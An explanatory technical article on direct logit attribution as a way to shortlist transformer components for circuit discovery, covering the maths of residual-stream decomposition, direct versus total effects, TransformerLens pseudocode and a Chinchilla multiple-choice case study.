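# Direct logit attribution as a screening tool for circuit discovery, compared with ablation and gradient methods

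## What is a circuit, and what are its components?

Direct logit attribution estimates how much each part of a language model contributes to the model's prediction of the next word. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. The method scores every part from a single run of the model, and researchers use the scores to decide which parts to study more closely. Closer study usually means altering a part, running the model again and measuring how the prediction changes, which is slow in a model with thousands of parts. Judging direct logit attribution as a screening tool requires some knowledge of what the parts are and the different ways a part can matter.

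### From prompt to prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and most other language models. They receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences of this form to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers.

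The first step is the embedding, in which the model looks up a vector for each token. This vector has several hundred numbers in a small model and far more in a large one. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each token position carries through the network. Every later component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it.

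Each layer begins with attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. For a given position, such as the final "to", a head computes a query vector from the residual stream there. It also computes a key vector and a value vector from the stream at that position and at each earlier one. A softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "to". If most of the weight is on "Mary", the head has in effect copied information about Mary to the position where the model makes its prediction.

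The usual description of a transformer stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding up the results. Each head is therefore a separate additive component, even though software combines the heads into one multiplication for speed.

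The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after the heads and processes each position independently. It feeds the stream at that position into a large set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds a weighted sum of their activations back to the stream. Because this output is a sum over neurons, researchers can treat either the whole MLP or a single neuron as the component.

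Components add their outputs to the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. What a head writes in layer 2 is therefore still available to a head in layer 9, unless something in between has cancelled it. This means any component can influence any later one, and can also influence the output directly.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, mainly by dividing the vector by a measure of its size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one direction for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, which a softmax converts to probabilities. To predict the word after "to", the model uses only the stream at "to", the last position, in these final steps.

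Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little except in comparison with others. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

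### Circuits

A circuit is the subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the whole model, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John sentences.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a more recent example of such an account. Three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters were given a list of sentences with invented labels, in which complaints are followed by "bar" and pleasant remarks by "foo", and then a new sentence with the label missing. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose stored class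 matches that of the new sentence, and copy those labels forward. Some two dozen others suppress whichever label came last, which offsets a bias towards recent labels. The same computation appears in all three models, but different heads perform it.

That circuit also shows that one or two components need not dominate. No head in it contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer's logit, so a total of 1.3 nats must come from at least seven heads. A nat is a unit on the natural-logarithm scale; a lead of 2 nats makes one answer about seven times as probable as another.

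Researchers usually test a proposed circuit for necessity, meaning that the behaviour suffers without it, and for sufficiency, meaning that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Neither test guarantees a unique circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues against speaking of "the" circuit for a task, since changing the prompts or the extraction settings can produce structurally different circuits that perform the same computation. The circuit found depends at least as much on the scoring method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with two automatic methods. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%.

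Circuit searches have to be selective because models have so many components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and these 156 components have about 10^47 possible subsets. Li and Subramani count 234 components in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B from Alibaba. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, has 80 layers of 64 heads each, or more than 5,000 heads (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). If each neuron counts as a component, the models in Li and Subramani's study have between 229,376 and 350,208 components. Testing components separately takes a new run of the model for each component on each prompt. To learn what a head does, a researcher must then study its attention patterns and design experiments for it, so the search begins with choosing which components to examine this way.

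### Direct, indirect and total effect

The standard test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, an average, or its value on another prompt, then reruns the rest of the model. The change in the answer shows how much the model depended on the original output.

A component of a transformer can affect the answer by more than one route. If A is the component under study, B is the logit of the answer, and C stands for all the components after A, then A affects B both directly (A → B) and through C (A → C → B).

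The terms for distinguishing the routes come from the study of causation in medicine and social science. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk chemically, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Comparing only women on the pill with women off it would show the two effects combined.

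To state this exactly, write C = g(A) and B = f(A, C), and suppose that A changes from a to a′. Then:

- the total effect is f(a′, g(a′)) − f(a, g(a)): A changes and C responds as it naturally would;
- the direct effect is f(a′, g(a)) − f(a, g(a)): A changes, but C keeps the value it had before;
- the indirect effect is f(a, g(a′)) − f(a, g(a)): A keeps its old value, but C takes the value it would have had if A had changed.

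In medicine, the last two are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. This problem doesn't arise in a neural network, where a researcher can rerun the same prompt and set any internal value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore applied the definitions to transformers.

Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. For example, suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Taking the drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone is useless, taking it without the drug does nothing either, so the indirect effect is also zero. But the total effect is not zero, because a patient given the drug also takes aspirin and is cured.

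In a transformer, the direct and indirect effects on a logit do sum to the total effect if the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed, because the residual stream adds A's output to C's before the unembedding. This holds however complicated C's response to A is. Suppose that removing a head directly lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1.0, and that later heads which relied on it now contribute 0.5 less. The total loss is then 1.5. If the later heads had instead contributed 0.8 more, the total loss would have been 0.2.

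An older usage of "indirect effect" can confuse a reader who moves between papers. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought these ideas to language models in a study of gender bias, where they treated a change in the prompt as the cause. Replacing "The nurse said that" with "The man said that" moved the odds of "he" against "she" from 0.14 to about 13. To measure how much of such a shift passes through a given neuron or head, they kept the original prompt and gave the component the value it would take on the altered one. They called the result an indirect effect because the influence runs from the prompt through the component. In the terms defined above, the component itself is the cause and everything after it is free to react, so the same experiment measures a total effect.

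When a paper calls a component "important", it can therefore mean any of three things. Which one applies depends largely on the component's position in the circuit. A head near the end that writes the answer into the stream at the last token tends to have a large direct effect. A head that prepares information for other heads tends to have a large indirect effect and may have no direct effect. For example, if it writes at the position of "Mary", its output can reach the prediction after "to" only through a later head that moves it there.

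Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect, while ablation and activation patching measure its total effect. Activation patching replaces a component's value with the one it took on a contrasting prompt. Gradient methods approximate patching with less compute, so they are also meant to estimate the total effect. Rankings by direct and total effect need not agree, and in practice they agree loosely. When Lieberum and colleagues compared the two effects for the Chinchilla components with the largest direct effects, the total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat".

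### Where the method came from

The earliest source of direct logit attribution is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, described on the forum LessWrong in 2020. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network to get a provisional prediction at each layer. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues, working with toy transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, applied the idea to individual components. They argued that because the stream at any layer is a sum of many heads' and neurons' outputs, it makes more sense to connect each term to the logits than to decode the running total. Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small followed in November 2022. Janiak, Rager and colleagues credit all three works as sources of the technique in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023). The models in those three works are tiny by current standards,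 but the technique remains in use. Lieberum and colleagues applied it to Chinchilla in 2023, and in November 2026 Gao and Gao computed the direct contribution of every head and MLP in their models. On each prompt the contributions added up to the model's own answer logit to within 0.05 nats.

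## Why do one forward pass and dot products rank every component?

Direct logit attribution can score every component at once because a transformer produces its logits by adding its components' output vectors and then applying operations that are all linear except the division in the final normalisation layer. The method holds the divisor fixed, which makes the division linear too. Applying a linear operation to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results.

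### The sum

Let x be the final residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. It is the starting vector plus everything that the components added there:

x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here e is the embedding, including GPT-2's position vector, and each c is the output of one attention head or one MLP. Some models also add a fixed bias vector in each layer, which makes one more term. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) counts the embedding as a component too, for simplicity.

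This sum is exact. Heads and MLPs are far from linear in their inputs, but the method uses only the outputs they produced in the forward pass, so it doesn't need to model how they would respond to other inputs. The normalisation steps before the earlier layers can be ignored for the same reason.

### Normalisation with a frozen scale

Many current models use RMSNorm as their final normalisation. It divides the stream by its root mean square, σ(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), where d is the number of coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain. With γ for the vector of gains, ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication and u for the unembedding direction of a token, the token's logit is

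logit = (γ ⊙ x) · u / σ(x)

The trouble is σ(x), which depends on the whole stream, so no component has a share of it that could be worked out separately. The method therefore records the value of σ from the forward pass and treats it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that this makes the normalisation linear without changing the computed result. Writing w for γ ⊙ u, the logit becomes

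logit = e·w/σ + c₁·w/σ + c₂·w/σ + … + cₙ·w/σ

The term c·w/σ is the component's direct contribution. On a given prompt, w and σ are the same for every component. One forward pass supplies σ and all the outputs, and each score then takes one dot product. So Lieberum and colleagues could score all of Chinchilla's heads and MLPs in parallel, without rerunning the 70-billion-parameter model for each one.

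GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s(x) instead of σ(x), and adds a learned bias vector β at the end. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) gives a distributive law for it: each term of the sum loses its own mean, all terms share the divisor, and β is left over. A component's contribution is then

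((c − mean(c)) ⊙ γ) · u / s(x)

and the logit is the sum of these contributions, including the embedding's, plus β·u and any bias in the unembedding itself. The leftover terms are the same on every prompt and belong to no component. The centring costs nothing extra. Subtracting the mean of c from c and then taking the dot product with w gives the same number as subtracting the mean of w from w, so a researcher can centre w once and use it for every component.

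Published formulas are often simpler. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the score as c·u, with neither gain nor divisor. Leaving out the divisor doesn't change the ranking on one prompt, because the divisor scales every score by the same factor. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes this point about text generation, where the divisor changes the size of the scores from step to step but not their order within a step. The divisor does matter when scores are averaged over prompts, because dividing by it gives more weight to prompts where it is small. Leaving out the gain is riskier, because the gain weights some coordinates more than others and omitting it can reorder the components. The short formula is safe if the unembedding already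 includes the gain, as in Lieberum and colleagues' setup for Chinchilla.

In a few models, the logits go through another step after the unembedding. Google's Gemma-4 models apply a softcap, a nonlinear function that keeps logits within a range. In such a model, the contributions add up to the logit before the cap, not to the final logit. Because the softcap is nonlinear, *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) left the Gemma-4 models out of a comparison that required scores linear in the residual stream.

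### Comparing one logit with others

A component that raises every logit by 2 gets a score of 2 for "Mary" without changing any probability. Scoring the logit difference avoids this, and only requires a different direction:

w = γ ⊙ (u_Mary − u_John)

A shift common to both names' logits now cancels. With LayerNorm, only the difference between the two names' bias terms remains, and with RMSNorm there are usually no bias terms.

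Gao and Gao apply the RMSNorm version of direct logit attribution to the two invented labels in their prompts. With twelve labelled examples in the prompt, the correct label led the other by 0.68 nats on average in Qwen3 4B. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats of this lead, heads in the nine layers before them contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. The rest of the model contributed roughly zero in total.

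When there is no natural wrong answer to compare with, both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda centre the logits by subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write this as replacing u with u minus the average unembedding direction. A logit difference doesn't need centring because the average cancels.

The comparison set affects which components look important. Lieberum and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D, and considered subtracting either the average over the whole vocabulary or the average over the four letters. With the vocabulary average, a component that pushes down every token except the four letters gets a positive score for the right letter, because that letter has risen relative to most other tokens. With the four-letter average, it scores zero. They chose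 the four letters because they wanted to know how the model picks the right one rather than how it recognises that the question calls for a letter, but they add that a full investigation would need both.

### A worked example

A toy model with two coordinates shows how to calculate each component's contribution. The first coordinate is the logit difference, so w = (1, 0), and the scale is 1. The stream starts at zero, and the components act in the order listed in the table.

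| Component | What it does | Output | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | writes to the second coordinate | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Head B | writes to the first coordinate | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Head E | reads the first coordinate and writes −0.75 times it | (−1.5, 0) | −1.5 |
| MLP M | reads the second coordinate, x, and writes max(0, x − 1) to the first | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Sum | | (2.5, 3) | 2.5 |

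Head E reads the 2 that B wrote in the first coordinate and writes −1.5 there. This is an example of erasure, in which a later component reads what an earlier one wrote and writes in the opposite direction. MLP M reads the 3 that A wrote in the second coordinate and writes 2 to the first. The model's output is the first coordinate of the final stream, 0 + 2 − 1.5 + 2 = 2.5.

B and M tie for the largest direct contribution to the answer, E contributes strongly against it, and A scores zero. That zero is correct for a direct contribution because A adds nothing to the coordinate that the output uses. But M would have written nothing without A, and E would have written nothing without B. The scores don't include either dependency, so ablation gives different numbers for this model.

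### Why the score is a direct effect

With a frozen scale, it is easy to work out a component's direct effect, the change in the output when only that component changes. Let R be the total of all the other contributions, including any biases. The logit, or logit difference, is

L = c·w/σ + R

Now replace the component's output c by some other vector c′, while every other component keeps its recorded output and σ stays as it was. R does not change, so

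L′ − L = c′·w/σ − c·w/σ

The direct effect of any replacement is therefore the new output's score minus the old output's score. Zero ablation sets c′ to the zero vector, which scores 0, so the direct effect is minus the component's score. The score thus equals the amount the logit would fall if the component's output were removed and the other components' outputs stayed the same. In the toy model, removing B's output and keeping the other three lowers the model's output by 2, from 2.5 to 0.5.

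McGrath and colleagues gave this derivation for RMSNorm. They say the score equals the direct effect of zero ablation, but under their formula the two have opposite signs, because they define an effect as the output after an intervention minus the output before it.

When the replacement comes from another prompt, how much its score matters depends on that prompt. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. Such an output rarely points towards the right token, so its score is usually close to zero and the direct effect is again about minus the original score.

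Replacing a component's output with its output from a contrasting prompt can give a different ranking. Suppose one head copies the right name and scores 2 for "Mary" over "John". On a prompt where "John" is right, the same head might score −2, so swapping in that output would have a direct effect of −4, twice the size of the original score. Another head might score 2 for "Mary" on both prompts, perhaps because it boosts common names, and swapping its output would have no direct effect. The two heads tie when ranked by score on the original prompt, but only the first contributes directly to the difference between the prompts. To compute a swap's direct effect, a researcher scores the component's outputs on both prompts with the w and σ of the original prompt. This takes a second forward pass but no separate run for each component.

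### What is exact and what is a choice

Apart from rounding, the contributions and biases sum exactly to the model's own logit, so comparing the sum with the logit is a good check on the code. A forgotten bias or a gain applied twice will show up as a gap. Gao and Gao's gap of less than 0.05 nats came from models running in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds coarsely.

A correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are right, because any division of the stream would give the same total. In the toy model, moving (5, 0) from head B to head E would change their scores to −3 and 3.5, but the total would still be 2.5. The division into heads and MLPs is preferable because it follows the architecture. Gao and Gao call the decomposition an accounting identity and use other experiments to test their circuit.

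Three choices also go into each score: the baseline, the target and the treatment of the scale.

Direct logit attribution compares each component with one that writes nothing, so a component that writes the same vector on every prompt gets full credit even though it works like a fixed bias. Subtracting a component's average score over many prompts would leave only the part that varies. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with a method that starts from direct contributions and traces them back through earlier components. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task, while credit to components of the known circuit fell sharply when the task was absent.

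For the target token, McGrath and colleagues use the one the model ranks highest, while Rushing and Nanda use the one that actually comes next in the text. These differ whenever the model's top prediction is wrong. The target can also be a word the model should avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a particular word, and scores attention layers and MLPs by what they add to that word's logit. The MLPs in every late layer raised the forbidden word's logit, whether or not the model used the word, while the attention contributions turned negative in the last layers. Scores for another word on the same prompts could have been quite different.

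The frozen scale is the least obvious of the three. If a component's output is exactly a tenth of the final stream, pointing in the same direction, the frozen scale gives it a tenth of the logit. But removing that output would shrink both the stream and the divisor by a tenth, so under RMSNorm the logit wouldn't change.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, take this as a reason to use a different direction. Their subject is VideoMamba, a video classifier that is not a transformer but also reads its answer from a residual stream through a final normalisation. They show that the plain classifier direction reproduces the logit exactly and yet is not the direction to which the logit is sensitive. Lengthening the stream leaves the logit unchanged, so the gradient contains only the part of w at right angles to the stream:

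gradient = (w − (w·x / x·x) x) / σ

The part removed made up 32–44% of the direction in their model. Frozen-scale scores sum to the logit, while scores computed with this gradient sum to zero because the gradient is at right angles to x, the sum of all the outputs.

A gradient describes only small changes, but a block of VideoMamba moved the stream by a median of 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient along the straight path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. A block's score is the amount by which the provisional logit, read off with the final normalisation and classifier, changed across that block. These scores also add up exactly to the total change in the provisional logit from the first block to the last, so exact addition alone doesn't justify freezing the scale. Freezing it is convenient because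 one direction serves every component, and a component's score does not depend on which others came before it. How far the scale moves after an ablation has to be measured separately.

### Splitting the sum further

The output of a head or an MLP is itself a sum, so taking the same dot product with each term splits the component's score into smaller parts. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, describes direct logit attribution at this finer level, with terms for single neurons and for the tokens a head attends to.

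If neuron j of an MLP has activation a and output vector d, it contributes

a (d·w) / σ

The factor d·w depends only on the model's weights and the target, so we compute it just once for all prompts with the same target. MLP M in the toy model has a single neuron, with output vector (1, 0) and an activation of 2. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and their contributions can largely cancel. Rushing and Nanda saw this in Pythia-160M, a small research model. They ablated a head and looked at the tokens where the last MLP compensated most for the loss. On the intact run, that MLP's contribution to the correct token's logit was almost always positive, but the contribution of the neuron that compensated most was usually negative.

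A head's score divides by token position. If the head gives position j the attention weight α, and the value vector v there becomes vW after multiplication by the head's output matrix W, then position j contributes

α (vW·w) / σ

Suppose head B of the toy model splits its attention equally between "Mary", whose value would write (5, 0) at full attention, and "John", whose value would write (−1, 0). Its score of 2 is then the sum of 2.5 from "Mary" and −0.5 from "John".

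Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this split to find heads that favour the wrong instruction. For example, a system message might tell the model to answer in English while the user asks for French. For each head, they add up the contributions to the logit of the answer's first word, with one total for the tokens of the system message and another for those of the user's request. They ignore the normalisation, which matters little here because dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change which is larger. Where the user's total exceeds the system's by a set margin, they scale up the head's values at the system message and scale down those at the user's request. On one set of simple conflicts, this raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%. This is good evidence that the split finds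 useful places to intervene, but it doesn't show that these heads act mainly through their direct contributions, because editing the values also changes the inputs to later components.

A contribution from the position of "Mary" does not necessarily come from the word itself, because earlier components have added their own outputs to the stream there by the time a late head reads it. With the attention weights and that layer's normalisation scale held fixed, the value vector is linear in the stream, so the position's contribution can be divided again among the components that wrote there. This does not explain the attention weight. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues distinguish between a head's queries and keys, which determine where it takes information from, and its value and output matrices, which determine what it does with that information. Chen and colleagues trace credit through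 queries and keys as well. Unlike the split by source position, this requires a rule for sharing out the credit, and they give a third each to the queries, the keys and the values.

Researchers can also change what they measure, because the derivation doesn't require w to come from one token or a pair of tokens. He et al. define a general score in which every row of the unembedding gets a weight. A weight of 1 on one token gives its logit, and weights of 1 and −1 give a logit difference. Weights of one half on "he" and "him" and minus one half on "she" and "her" would measure a preference for masculine pronouns. Whenever the weights sum to zero, anything common to all the rows cancels, as it does for a logit difference. The vector can also come from outside the unembedding, as in *reward-lens* (2026), which uses the vector that turns a reward model's final stream into a score.

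Direct logit attribution splits the stream into components, whereas He and colleagues keep the stream whole and split w into a learned set of shared features. On a prompt about a programmer filing a report after a crash, Qwen3.5 2B's logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The feature contributions summed to 20.43, leaving a remainder of −0.06, and the largest came from a feature related to software defects. The scores of the stream's components would also add up to 20.37, but they would show which parts of the model produced the difference, not which sense of "bug" it reflected.

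## How is the screen run, from prompts to a shortlist?

One forward pass gives every component a score on one prompt. To get a shortlist, a researcher scores the components on many prompts that require the same skill, averages each component's scores and keeps the components with the highest averages. The computation takes a few lines of code, so most of the effort goes into choosing the prompts and checking the scores.

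### Choosing the prompts

Each prompt needs a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and the model should usually prefer the right one. Otherwise the ranking reflects how the model fails. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied how models compare numbers, using prompts like "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" with the answers "Yes" and "No". They tested models on 1,000 of these prompts and analysed only models that preferred the right answer at least 98% of the time.

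Both answers should be single tokens, because the logits at the end of the prompt cover only the next token. Tokens often include the preceding space, so " road" and "road" are different tokens with different unembedding directions. If a name splits into several tokens, it is simplest to choose another. Scoring only the first token also works if the right and wrong answers differ there. A researcher can score the second token by adding the first to the prompt, but that is a separate prediction with its own ranking.

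Models can also spread a prediction over several nearly identical tokens. Lieberum and colleagues ended their multiple-choice prompts with "Answer: (" so that Chinchilla would put its probability on the bare letter. When they relabelled the options 1 to 4, they had to reword the prompt and add up the probabilities of several tokens, including the number spelled out. This summed probability is not linear in the residual stream, so no single direction gives each component's direct contribution to it.

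### Computing the scores

The pseudocode below uses function names from TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for interpretability research. It assumes that all prompts have the same number of tokens, so the last position is the same for each.

```
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompts)
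parts, names = cache.get_full_resid_decomposition(
    expand_neurons=False, pos_slice=-1, return_labels=True)
scores = cache.logit_attrs(parts, right, wrong, pos_slice=-1)

for each prompt:
    total = sum of scores + b_U[right] - b_U[wrong]
    stop if total differs from logits[right] - logits[wrong]

average each component's scores over the prompts
sort heads and MLPs by average score, highest first
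plot the running total of the positive averages
```

`run_with_cache` runs the model and saves its internal values, including the scale of the final normalisation. `get_full_resid_decomposition` returns the vectors that the heads, MLPs and embeddings added at the last position, plus one row for biases. `logit_attrs` divides these vectors by the saved scale and takes their dot products with the difference between the two answers' unembedding directions. `b_U` is the unembedding bias. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a longer example that aims to replicate Wang and colleagues' analysis of the Mary-and-John sentences.

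The second line of the code is easy to leave out because older versions of the library did the same thing automatically, multiplying the gain of the final normalisation into the unembedding when they loaded a model. Version 3.0, announced in April 2026 (Larson, *TransformerLens 3.0*), introduced a loader that keeps the original weights. `logit_attrs` still divides by the scale without applying the gain, so the scores omit the gain unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists direct logit attribution among the analyses that need this call and describes attributions from the raw weights as "wrong". The old loader, HookedTransformer, still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

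The library's documentation is inconsistent about whether the scoring functions support the new loader. In the June 2026 source code, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), one comment restricts the helper functions to HookedTransformer, but another describes the function that separates the heads as working with both loaders. Comparing the total with the model's logits shows whether the scores are right for a particular model.

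Setting `expand_neurons=True` scores each MLP neuron separately but can use a lot of memory. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, each with an output vector of 768 numbers, so storing them takes about 28 million numbers per prompt even at a single position. The current code has an option, `project_output_onto`, that takes the dot product with a chosen direction before building these vectors, leaving one number per neuron. This option bypasses `logit_attrs`, so the user has to apply the scale by setting `apply_ln=True`. Using that setting in the pseudocode above would divide by the scale twice.

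### Checking the sum

If the total differs from the model's own logit difference by more than rounding error, there are a few likely causes.

Forgetting the biases is a common mistake. In GPT-2, each attention layer adds a bias vector that belongs to no single head, so a sum over heads leaves it out. The unembedding also has a bias after `enable_compatibility_mode`, because the function moves the final LayerNorm's bias there. `logit_attrs` doesn't include this bias, so the pseudocode adds it separately.

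Biases can also move between rows without changing the total. A head's value vectors may contain a fixed bias. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output on every prompt. By default, `enable_compatibility_mode` moves that vector to the layer's bias, which changes the head's score without changing the model's behavior.

The total doesn't work as a check if the list includes a "remainder" row, which some TransformerLens functions offer. The library computes the remainder by subtracting the listed components from the full residual stream, so the rows add up to the stream even when one of them is wrong.

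Some models, including the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo 2, normalise the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream. A head's raw output then differs from what it adds to the stream. To correct for this, a researcher freezes the scale of this normalisation too and applies its gain. The June 2026 code for separating heads stops after multiplying by the output matrix, so the researcher has to add this correction.

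Another mistake is to normalise each component's output on its own, which gives every output its own divisor. A small output can then receive as large a score as a big one, and the scores no longer add up to the logit. TransformerLens offers this option only for the logit lens, which decodes the running total at each layer. A smaller library, mlxterp, has a single function that scores whole attention layers and MLPs. According to its *Circuit Discovery Guide*, the function passes each output through the final normalisation, and the scores may not sum exactly to the logit. They should if every output is divided by the divisor saved from the original run.

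In models that cap their logits, such as Gemma-4, the total has to be compared with the uncapped logits, but software may return only the capped values. If the cap has the form y = k·tanh(z/k), a researcher can recover the uncapped logit for each of the two answers using z = k·artanh(y/k).

The logits used for the check should come from the same run as the scores. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which blocks it selects. Changing the weights' format can therefore slightly alter the model's logits. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in a test of Mixtral in 16-bit arithmetic.

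The contributions still add up correctly if the setup uses the wrong answer token or the wrong position, so it helps to print the model's most likely next tokens for a few prompts.

### Averaging and choosing a cut-off

The usual ranking sorts components by their signed average, from those that most favour the right answer to those that most favour the wrong one. Components at the bottom can matter too, such as the heads in Gao and Gao's labelling circuit that suppress the most recent label. Sorting by absolute value would put these heads next to the ones that promote the answer.

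Large effects with opposite signs can cancel in an average. Suppose a component always adds 4 to the logit of "A" in a multiple-choice test. After subtracting the average over the four letters, it scores +3 when A is right and −1 otherwise. If each letter is right equally often, its average score is zero. That is a fair measure of how much it helps find the right answer, but it doesn't show the component's strong bias towards A. If A happened to be right more often in the sample, the component would get a positive average and might make the shortlist.

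A component that raises "A" by 4 only when A is the correct answer would average 0.75, because it scores 3 on a quarter of the prompts and zero on the rest. It could rank below a component that scores 1 on every prompt, even though it has the largest effect of any component on questions whose answer is A. Averaging the scores separately for each correct answer shows both problems.

The last step is to decide how many components to keep. A cumulative curve adds up the positive averages from the top of the ranking, and the cut-off is the point where the running total reaches a chosen share of the sum of all positive averages. In the toy model from the previous section, head B and MLP M score 2 each, so an 80% cut-off keeps both. If the share were instead taken of the model's actual output, which is 2.5 because head E contributes −1.5, either component alone would reach 80%.

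### Chinchilla: from 5,200 components to 45

Lieberum and colleagues ran the screen on all 5,200 of Chinchilla's heads and MLPs. They used questions from six topics on which Chinchilla does well in MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. They studied how the model produces the letter of the correct answer rather than how it determines which answer is correct.

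Smaller models do poorly at that step. When choosing among four letters, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla got 68% of MMLU right, while a 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about as good as guessing. The smaller version rose to 32% when Lieberum and colleagues instead scored the probability it gave to the text of each answer, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter.

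They scored every component at the last token of 128 randomly chosen prompts, subtracting the average over A, B, C and D. A few components had moderately large scores, and a long tail had small ones. The top 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of the model's total, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect.

An average can hide large differences between answer letters. Most of the MLPs strongly raised one or two letters when those letters were right, but did little for the other letters or even lowered them. Lieberum and colleagues also point out that treating a whole MLP as one component hides which of its neurons are active.

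#### Testing the shortlist

Next, they patched each of the 45 components separately. They took two questions, usually with different right letters, and replaced the component's output on the first question with its output on the second. To measure the component's total effect, they calculated how much the logit of the second question's right letter rose relative to those of the other letters.

The total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". Part of the mismatch may come from the different baselines, since patching compares a component's output with its output on another question, while direct logit attribution compares it with no output.

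The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later parts of the model might weaken overly strong logits, but did not test this. Other possible causes were the frozen scale and side effects of mixing values from two prompts.

The opposite happened with head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18), which made the shortlist with a small direct effect but had a very large total effect. Further patching showed that it attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer and brings information from there to the last position. Later heads use that information to find the matching letter. Its score leaves out this indirect contribution, which is its main one. The experiment revealed this only because the head's direct effect was large enough to put it among the 45. The researchers did not patch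 the other components one by one, so a similar head with a slightly lower score would not have appeared in the comparison. They found more such heads by tracing back from the shortlist.

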